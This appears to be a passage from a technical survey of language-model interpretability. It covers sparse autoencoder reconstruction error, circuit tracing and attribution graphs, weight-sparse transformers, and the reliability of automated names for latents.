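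The size of the error was even easier to predict. A linear probe on x accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in ‖e‖². Squared length is not a linear function in general, but it is linear if a vector is a sum of perpendicular features that are each either off or on at a fixed strength. Suppose there are two such features, with strengths 2 and 3. When both are on, the vector is (2, 3) and its squared length is 13. When only the first is on, the vector is (2, 0) and its squared length is 4. The dot product with the fixed vector (2, 3) also gives 13 and 4. So one explanation is that much of the error consists of ordinary sparse features that the SAE hasn't learned yet.

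#### Why larger SAEs fail in the same places

Engels and colleagues then compared SAEs of different sizes on the same tokens. Multiplying the smaller SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted the larger SAE's error well. The larger SAE mostly did badly on the same contexts as the smaller one, and it reduced the error on each slightly instead of fixing the worst failures.

They propose that the error has three parts:

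error = features not yet learned + dense structure + error that the SAE introduces

Dense structure is anything in the activation that a few directions can't represent, whether noise or features with a more complicated shape. Introduced error comes from the SAE's imperfect estimates of the features it has learned. A larger dictionary reduces only the remaining part, the error from features the SAE hasn't learned. If a large dictionary's error is mostly dense structure and introduced error, a bigger one will fail on the same tokens.

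The measurements fit this account. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the linearly predictable error fell as dictionaries grew, while the remainder stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total for one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which the survey gives as

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

for a dictionary of n latents. This predicts an FVU of 0.31 for about 16,000 latents and 0.22 for about a million. By then, 85% of the error is the 0.186 that no number of latents would remove. That floor is an extrapolation, and it applies to this kind of SAE at this level of sparsity, so a different method might get below it.

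#### What the nonlinear remainder may be

Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part that the matrix couldn't predict. They found its size harder to predict from x than the size of the linear error. They also trained new SAEs separately on the two kinds of error, which they took from an SAE that had left roughly equal amounts of each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretation. Nonlinear error therefore seems to contain fewer unlearned features, although the differences are too small to suggest that the two kinds of error are completely distinct.

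Their best guess is that the nonlinear part is mostly error that the SAE introduces. To test this on activations with known contents, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as the real activations and passed them through the SAE again. They could then hide some latents to imitate unlearned features, add noise before the SAE to imitate dense structure, and add noise after it to imitate introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error. But the method failed when they built activations from random directions instead, so the conclusion depends on real features being arranged more like an SAE's latents than like random vectors.

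Gradient pursuit, a slower and more careful way to choose which latents to activate, cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. This is some evidence against the idea that the SAE introduces the nonlinear error by choosing latents poorly. Using the outputs of SAEs on the preceding components of the model worked somewhat better, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

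*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the other half of the account, that much of the linear error consists of features the SAE has not learned. SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of that error was linearly predictable. The narrower subject apparently left room in the dictionary for features that the general one had missed.

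### Does the error matter to behaviour?

An FVU of 0.2 could be harmless if the missing fifth were noise that later layers ignore, and some of it may be. To check whether noise could explain the floor in their scaling law, Gao and colleagues tested how well SAEs reconstruct random data. Doubling the dictionary cuts the reducible error by about 16% on GPT-2 activations, but cuts the error on noise by less than 3%. A noisy component in real activations would therefore look much like a floor.

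An experiment by Braun and colleagues, described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also gives direct evidence that variance can be irrelevant to behaviour. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents in the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, but when they scrambled that direction after the first token, the model's output barely changed. An SAE that ignored the direction would have had a worse FVU while losing almost nothing that affects the output.

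But a part of the model's activity that holds little of the variance can still have a large effect on its behaviour. The same survey reports a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split the model's internal representations of concepts into two parts. The first part used directions chosen for their effect on which words the model produces, and held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did this in only 5%. The experiment used a proprietary model, and nobody has shown that SAEs miss the small part in particular.

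The rise in loss shows that at least some of the missing activity matters. Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately and found that each improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear part therefore affects the predictions, even if no latent could represent it.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that SAEs were discarding what the model needed most. Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), using random changes that respect how real activations vary, and found that ordinary SAE errors had about the same effect. This removes the reason to think the errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't suggest they are harmless, since realistic random changes of that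 size also damage the model.

Researchers can't tell from the size of the error what information the model has lost. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different information. Suppose, for example, that one entry of an activation shows whether a text is in Korean and another shows whether it is a question. One SAE gets the first entry wrong by 0.5, and another gets the second wrong by 0.5. Their errors are equal, but a researcher who wants to detect Korean can use only the second SAE.

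Average loss also barely changes when the failure is rare. If an SAE drops a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, and the loss on that token rises by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005. A missing feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour would not show up in any of the three measures.

### Designs that shrink the error

End-to-end training reduces the damage by penalizing the SAE for changing the model's predictions, as well as for failing to match its activations. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, SAEs trained this way raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs of the same sparsity. The method needs much more compute, because every training step also runs the language model.

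*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that training SAEs in the ordinary way and adding the penalty only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run, works about as well. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap between the loss with the SAE and the original loss. In the worked example, closing half the gap would raise effective compute from a hundredth to about a fifteenth.

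Other repairs gave similar gains, including the one in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), which leaves the SAE unchanged and slightly adjusts the language model around it. Combining the repairs added little, and Karvonen concluded that they probably all fixed the same simple error. If so, some of the lost performance in older results came from a correctable training flaw rather than missing concepts.

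Delisle and Tan addressed massive activations by removing the dominant direction before passing the activation to the SAE and adding it back afterwards. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error outside that direction by 33.9%, which would lower it from 33% to about 22%. In the other models they tested, the error fell by between 0.8% and 4.9%. The damage to predictions fell by up to 44%.

Researchers can also allow more latents per token. In their 2026 suite for Qwen3, He and colleagues compared SAEs with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. The variance explained hardly changed, but the model generally kept more of its performance with 160. Measuring only the variance would therefore have understated the benefit of the extra latents. The drawback is that a person then has twice as many latents to interpret on every token.

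A smaller error doesn't necessarily mean better latents. Karvonen's repaired SAEs did better on some tests of whether latents match known concepts and worse on others. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. One popular design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but had a close match for only 3 of the features. A plain TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

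## Does a list of features say how the model computes?

To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know both its features and the rules by which some features activate others. A complete list of features would leave out these rules, which can differ between two models with identical features.

Suppose two models both complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and both have active features for Dallas, Texas and "say Austin". In the first model, Dallas activates Texas, which activates "say Austin". The second has memorized the sentence, so Dallas activates "say Austin" directly and Texas has no effect on the answer. The list of active features is the same for both, but if someone switched off Texas, only the first model would stop answering "Austin".

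In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for finding such rules. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### Replacing the MLP layers

When researchers train SAEs at successive layers, the MLP layer between them is nonlinear, so the effect of an earlier latent on a later one depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this problem. Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its latents stand in for the layer's computation.

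Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer, and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a₁ + W_dec,2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's latents, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

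The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers. About 235 were active on each token, and the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. Training a transcoder requires substantial computation upfront. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers and keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer research model. With 10 million latents in the transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The score is low partly because errors compound from layer to layer.

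To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. It adds the transcoder's errors back at every layer and token, and copies the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run on that prompt. These steps guarantee that its output matches the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

### Tracing Dallas to Austin

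With those quantities frozen, each latent's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. An attribution graph displays these sums. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

contribution = activation of s × connection weight from s to t

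Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" latent becomes active when its input exceeds 1. A "Texas" latent with activation 4 and connection weight 0.3 contributes 1.2. A "say a capital" latent with activation 2 and weight 0.4 contributes 0.8, and an error node contributes −0.2. The total is 1.8, so "say Austin" is active. Without the "Texas" latent, the total would be 0.6 and "say Austin" would be inactive. If an error node had supplied most of the 1.8, the sum would still be correct, but nobody could trace that part of the input back any further, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

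The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm follows influence backwards from the output and removes the nodes and edges that matter least. With the default settings, it reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off between the graph's size and its completeness score for a prompt about an acronym. The score is the share of the input to influential nodes that the graph accounts for, with removed nodes counted as errors.

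| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

People then read the remaining nodes, label them, and group those that play similar roles. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so Haiku resembles both imaginary models.

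All this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues next intervened in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then suppressed the Texas group and activated a California group, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer.

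Intervention experiments are weaker evidence for the details of the graph. The researchers usually change whole groups of latents, often by more than is needed to switch them off, and Ameisen and colleagues typically pick the range of layers where the effect is largest. They also hold the edited activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the predicted effects before that layer occur automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

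Broader tests gave mixed results. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. One layer after an edit, the changes in the original model and the local replacement model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

### How often does tracing work?

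Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that they got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even there they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the circuit for one prompt, even when the prompt has only tens of words. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library that lets outside researchers make attribution graphs for popular open models.

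The most important gap is attention. For each token, an attention head (one of several units in an attention layer) computes a query and compares it with a key from each earlier token. The better the match, the more information the head copies from that token. Circuit tracing takes these matches from the original run as given, so the graph can show what information moved between tokens but doesn't explain why the head moved it.

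Sometimes that choice is the whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. In their graph, the answer "B" traced back to a latent that is active on tokens after "(B)", but the graph didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Searching by hand, they found three "correct answer" latents that mattered, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. They say that in many cases this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless".

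Error nodes can also hide why a model responded as it did. In one test, a user asked in scrambled text for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its cause. This failure matters for using the graphs for safety, because people who want to get around a model's safeguards have good reason to write unusual prompts.

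The graphs also leave out inactive latents, although an output can depend on a latent being inactive. In Haiku, latents for "can't answer" are active by default when someone asks a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model has learned little else about the person, this suppression can lead to a made-up answer. A graph of the active latents wouldn't show the suppressed ones unless a researcher already suspected their role and added them.

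### One prompt or every prompt?

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, but a claim about how a model adds numbers or what makes it refuse a request has to hold across many prompts, including ones nobody has traced.

The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so they are a natural place to look for general rules. The direct connection between two latents is the dot product of what the first writes and what the second reads:

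V = (sum of the source's decoder directions before the target's layer) · (target's encoder direction)

Millions of latents share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection. Two latents that are never active together can have a large V that has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying V by a measure of how strongly the two latents are active together. The adjusted connections are easier to interpret, but the adjustment hides suppression. If one latent always turns off another, the two are never active together, so their adjusted connection is zero.

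Two-digit addition is their best case. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and studied only the latents active on at least 10 of them. Most of the connections made sense. Some latents track the approximate size of the sum, while others work like a lookup table for the last digit, so that "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "sum ends in 5". For 36 + 59, suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91, so even in this case the account only partly predicts what an intervention will do.

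Ordinary language is harder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all twelve, but found none. Each prompt activated some subset of more specialized latents, so a circuit for one prompt would lack parts of the circuit for another.

#### Testing consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this problem on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. Researchers usually check that a circuit is necessary (removing it harms performance) and sufficient (it can do the task alone). The study also checks whether a circuit is consistent (different examples of a task use mostly the same parts) and specific (removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would).

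For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer and kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the parts they kept for at least half of the examples. They did this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers were consistent across a task's examples. With one scoring method, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits made of neurons, the median coverage was only 3.9%, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's.

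SAE latents might seem likely to have both properties. The researchers tested them in one model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents at each layer:

| Parts of the circuit | Share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
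| SAE latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |

The latent circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, which makes them easier to read. They were only slightly more consistent, though, and most of that advantage came from addition.

In one task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. Removing the 256 latents that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top latents instead cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. The researchers conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from example to example. Studying only the shared latents would therefore miss the ones that select the name.

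Low consistency could mean that the dictionary splits one feature among many interchangeable latents. If so, a larger dictionary should lower consistency further. The researchers tried dictionaries four times as large on three tasks. Consistency stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on the third, addition, so splitting probably isn't the main cause.

On the task prompts, the study's SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22, near the end of the 26-layer model. The researchers held this error fixed, so no circuit of latents could include the unexplained variance.

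There is also no standard way to decide which parts belong in a circuit. The study compared two scoring methods for circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. On the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so changing the method could change the circuit more than changing the task did.

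These results may not hold for larger models or longer tasks. Still, a circuit that passes the usual tests can be a poor guide to how the model does the task in general.

### What do a latent's weights show?

Another way to avoid depending on particular prompts is to study each latent's connections to the rest of the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare an SAE latent's directions with the model's own weights in four ways. They calculate:

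- which input tokens should activate the latent
- which output tokens it should make more likely
- how it changes what the next attention layer looks for, through its queries
- how it changes which tokens attract attention, through its keys

They count a latent as "semantic" if its input or output tokens form a clear cluster. The top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the latent's effect must be concentrated on a few tokens. One latent in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, for example, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

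On output tokens, an average of 24% of latents passed all three tests in the smaller Gemma 2 model, and 26% in the larger one. These percentages depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at each test's median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so about half of that layer's latents pass each test by design. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing layers than for estimating how many latents have a meaning.

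In Llama 3.1, almost no latents in the early layers passed on output tokens, but over 50% did at the last layer. The trend reversed on input tokens, where the pass rate was negligible after the first third of the model. Early latents in this model mostly respond to incoming words, while late ones mostly make particular next words more likely.

Liu and Deng tested the predictions by switching latents off. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic latent did. They also found latents at every depth that specialize in directing the next layer's attention, and removing those changed attention far more than removing matched latents did. This second result begins to describe how attention is directed, a step that circuit tracing leaves out.

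The method doesn't need a language model to write explanations, and it gives each latent a role that researchers can test. But roughly three-quarters of the latents in the Gemma models fail the output test. Some of them may represent ideas that no short list of similar words can capture. And knowing that a latent promotes "freezer" doesn't explain how the model detected that the sentence was about a freezer.

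### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI instead trained models with very few connections to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code, with all but the largest weights set to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many entries.

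The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They set everything outside the circuit to its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on training text. Removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed performance on the circuit's task.

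One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In an early MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
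3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the final token, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

This account explains why the model attends to the opening mark, whereas an attribution graph takes that attention as given. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended circuit tracing to attention by measuring how queries and keys interact. Gao and colleagues credit them with progress but say the result usually isn't a simple circuit, because superposition spreads the computation across several heads.

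The sparse circuits also passed a harder test, in which Gao and colleagues used one to predict a mistake on new inputs. To decide whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two, a sparse model averages a "bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Such a prediction is close to the standard for understanding that Sharkey and colleagues set.

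Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, yet each still took a researcher about a day to interpret. The two neurons and the attention channels in the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 283 for the main parts of the bracket circuit. Gao and colleagues doubt that they could have traced the bracket circuit without examples of the task to guide them.

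Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. Increasing the total size improves both ability and readability, but the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

They suggest two ways around this. One is to build a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for patterns that also occur in dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted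 string with a single mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect.

These circuits still explain tasks that people chose in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked instead whether a single weight has an understandable role across all the text a model was trained on. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight in OpenAI's sparse model, for example, matters on the words "import" and "from".

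To pass, a rule had to work on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed the strictest test, as did 10% in another sparse model and 1.5% in a dense model with the same design as the second sparse model. In Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text, 12% of weights seemed to have a good rule when it was tested on the text used to write it, but only 0.4% passed the strictest test.

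The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so some weights may have failed because their role involves meaning or a longer context. For the weights that passed, a rule predicts when the weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes.

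## How are millions of features named, and how good are the names?

Nobody can read millions of latents one at a time, so researchers have language models name them, which is called automated interpretation. They began with neurons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described how GPT-4 had written and scored a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older open model. Over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but the vast majority scored poorly. SAE latents get better scores than neurons, but a high score can overstate how good an explanation is.

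### From text to a name

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline with three steps:

1. Run the language model and its SAE over a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active, mark the active tokens, and ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common. This description is the latent's name.
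3. Give the name to a language model, the scorer, and test whether it can predict where the latent is active in other passages.

The third step matters because a language model usually supplies a name even if the passages have little in common. One latent in Marcílio-Jr and Eler's collection has a name that covers file extensions, abbreviations such as "MX", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

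### What each score misses

In OpenAI's original test, simulation, the scorer predicts how active the latent is on every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues introduced two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing, that need only yes-or-no answers. Their cost estimates are based on 100 passages per latent, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.

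| Test | The scorer's task | What a good score can hide | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the latent's strength on each token | Failures on weak activations, because researchers usually oversample the strongest passages | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | Decide whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage | A name that fits the passage but not the active tokens | $588 |
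| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones | A name that fits the tokens but ignores their context | $676 |

One latent in Gemma 2 scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. Its name described "verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. The scorer correctly accepted a marked "is", but such verbs are so common that the name didn't help it find the passages in which the latent was active.

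The typical name does better than chance, but not by a huge margin. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median score was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 on both for randomly assigned names. They also asked people to rate how well 81 names described the text. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

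All three tests concern the text that activates a latent, so they don't measure how the latent affects the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could be making the next word start with a capital letter or counting sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a latent with a detection score of 0.6 that makes Gemma 2 produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it.

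For such cases they introduced intervention scoring. The model writes text with and without a boost to the latent, and a scorer estimates how probable the name is after reading each version:

score = average log p(name | boosted text) − average log p(name | ordinary text)

A score of 2 would mean that the boost typically makes the name about seven times as probable. Boosting almost any latent strongly enough has an obvious effect, so researchers have to compare latents using boosts that change the model's predictions by the same overall amount. In Gemma 2, latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so some latents that seem to have no good name may need one that describes their effect on the model's output.

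Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, got the best results on both input and output tests by combining names derived from inputs with names derived from outputs. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, found that methods that rely on one measure, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions, so they argue for using several measures at once.

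### A plausible name with a precision of 30%

Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample of 10 million, and all 1,000 appear in dosage instructions such as "ibuprofen 200 mg". Of these tokens, 600 are drug names and 400 are numbers or units. Every example mentions a drug, so a language model names the latent "names of drugs". The whole sample contains 2,000 tokens that fit this name.

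| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Name fits | 600 | 1,400 |
| Name doesn't fit | 400 | 9,997,600 |

Precision is the share of tokens fitting the name on which the latent is active, here 600 of 2,000, or 30%. Recall is the share of the latent's active tokens that fit the name, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Someone who saw this latent's name on a dashboard would expect it to be active on every mention of a drug, but it is inactive on 70% of them.

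Yet the name would get an almost perfect detection score. Suppose the scorer is given 100 passages in which the latent is active and 100 random ones in which it isn't. It would accept all the active passages because they each contain a drug name. The 1,400 misleading tokens appear in fewer than 0.5% of the sample's 32-token passages, so the random passages would probably include at most one of them, and the scorer's accuracy would be close to 100%. If the 100 inactive passages all mentioned drugs but not doses, the scorer would accept those too, and its accuracy would fall to 50%, which is chance.

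Lamsiyah and colleagues say that if a name predicts a latent's activity on unseen text, that is only moderate evidence about the latent. For stronger evidence, they want tests with near misses like these and a check that the name distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues treated each of GPT-4's explanations as a claim that a GPT-2 XL neuron is active on all text that mentions a concept and on no other text. Even among the 0.6% of neurons with the most confident explanations, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. They also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that the model used them to carry the named concept. Neurons are often polysemantic, so the error rates for SAE latents may be lower.

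Random comparison passages also let many latents share one name. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, estimates that the average name supplies only 70% of the information needed to identify its latent. Identifying one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, so a name that supplies 9.8 bits could still refer to about 18 latents. McCann proves that sharing a name doesn't affect detection scores, because each latent is tested separately. Eighteen latents called "names of drugs" could all score well, but someone searching the dictionary for a drug latent couldn't use the name to choose between them.

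### Strong examples, weak activations and new text

If a latent is active on 1,000 tokens, its 40 strongest examples cover only 4% of those tokens. A name based on these examples may not fit the other 96%, where the latent is more weakly active.

Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that activates most strongly on passages about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A language model given only these passages named the latent after that concept. When the model was given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, its description also included zones, cushions, and words like "buff" and "Buffy", because the weaker passages showed that the latent was partly responding to spelling. The first name scored 0.74 on detection and the second 0.93.

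Mixing in weak examples can also hide a real pattern. Another latent's strongest passages describe food, often leftovers, and a name based on them scored 0.89. Given passages of all strengths, the language model wrote a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely above chance. On average, though, sampling across the range gave better names. Names based on the strongest examples were good at ruling out inactive passages but missed many weak activations, a problem that a test using only strong examples can't reveal.

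A name that fits a feature in one dataset may also fail in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, often seemed to share one simple concept, but the pattern did not hold consistently in a different dataset. A possible explanation is that a direction can match a concept within one dataset, or one small region of activation space, but not across all text. The researchers recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

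van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores of SAE latents depend on such choices. They aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment, in SAEs for two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the process at a time. For each change, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents. A value near 1 means that the same latents keep getting the high scores, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is essentially random. The values for Pythia-160M were:

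| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of example passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The language model that writes the names | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the name | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Drawing new passages from the same text almost completely reshuffled the rankings of latents by simulation and detection score. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Some of the change between text collections may be legitimate, because a latent for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

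Average scores were much steadier, with mean detection scores for Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections. An average can therefore be repeatable even when individual scores aren't, and a single run gives little evidence about which names to trust. Averages are also a poor guide to which SAE design is better. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and SAE design for less than 7%.

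Rewording a name without changing its meaning shouldn't affect its score much, but it changed fuzzing scores considerably. This is awkward because fuzzing was the test that agreed best with human judgments in Paulo and colleagues' study. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

### Good scores on random networks

Even a repeatable score may not show that a latent represents anything the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting networks, and had Llama 3.1 70B name and score 100 latents from each SAE.

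They tried three kinds of random network: one with every weight randomized, one with every weight randomized except the trained token embeddings, and Pythia with its weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for each token, so even two occurrences of "the" got unrelated vectors.

In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in an earlier test on a one-layer transformer, so the scores can sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones.

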